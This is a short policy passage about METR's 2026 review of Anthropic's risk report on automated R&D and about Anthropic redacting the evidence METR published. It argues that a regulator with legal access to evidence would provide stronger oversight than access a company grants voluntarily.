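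METR's work shows both the value and the weakness of access that a company grants voluntarily. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published about the acceleration of R&D, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but a regulator with its own legal right to see and publish evidence could weigh the concern and decide for itself what to publish.
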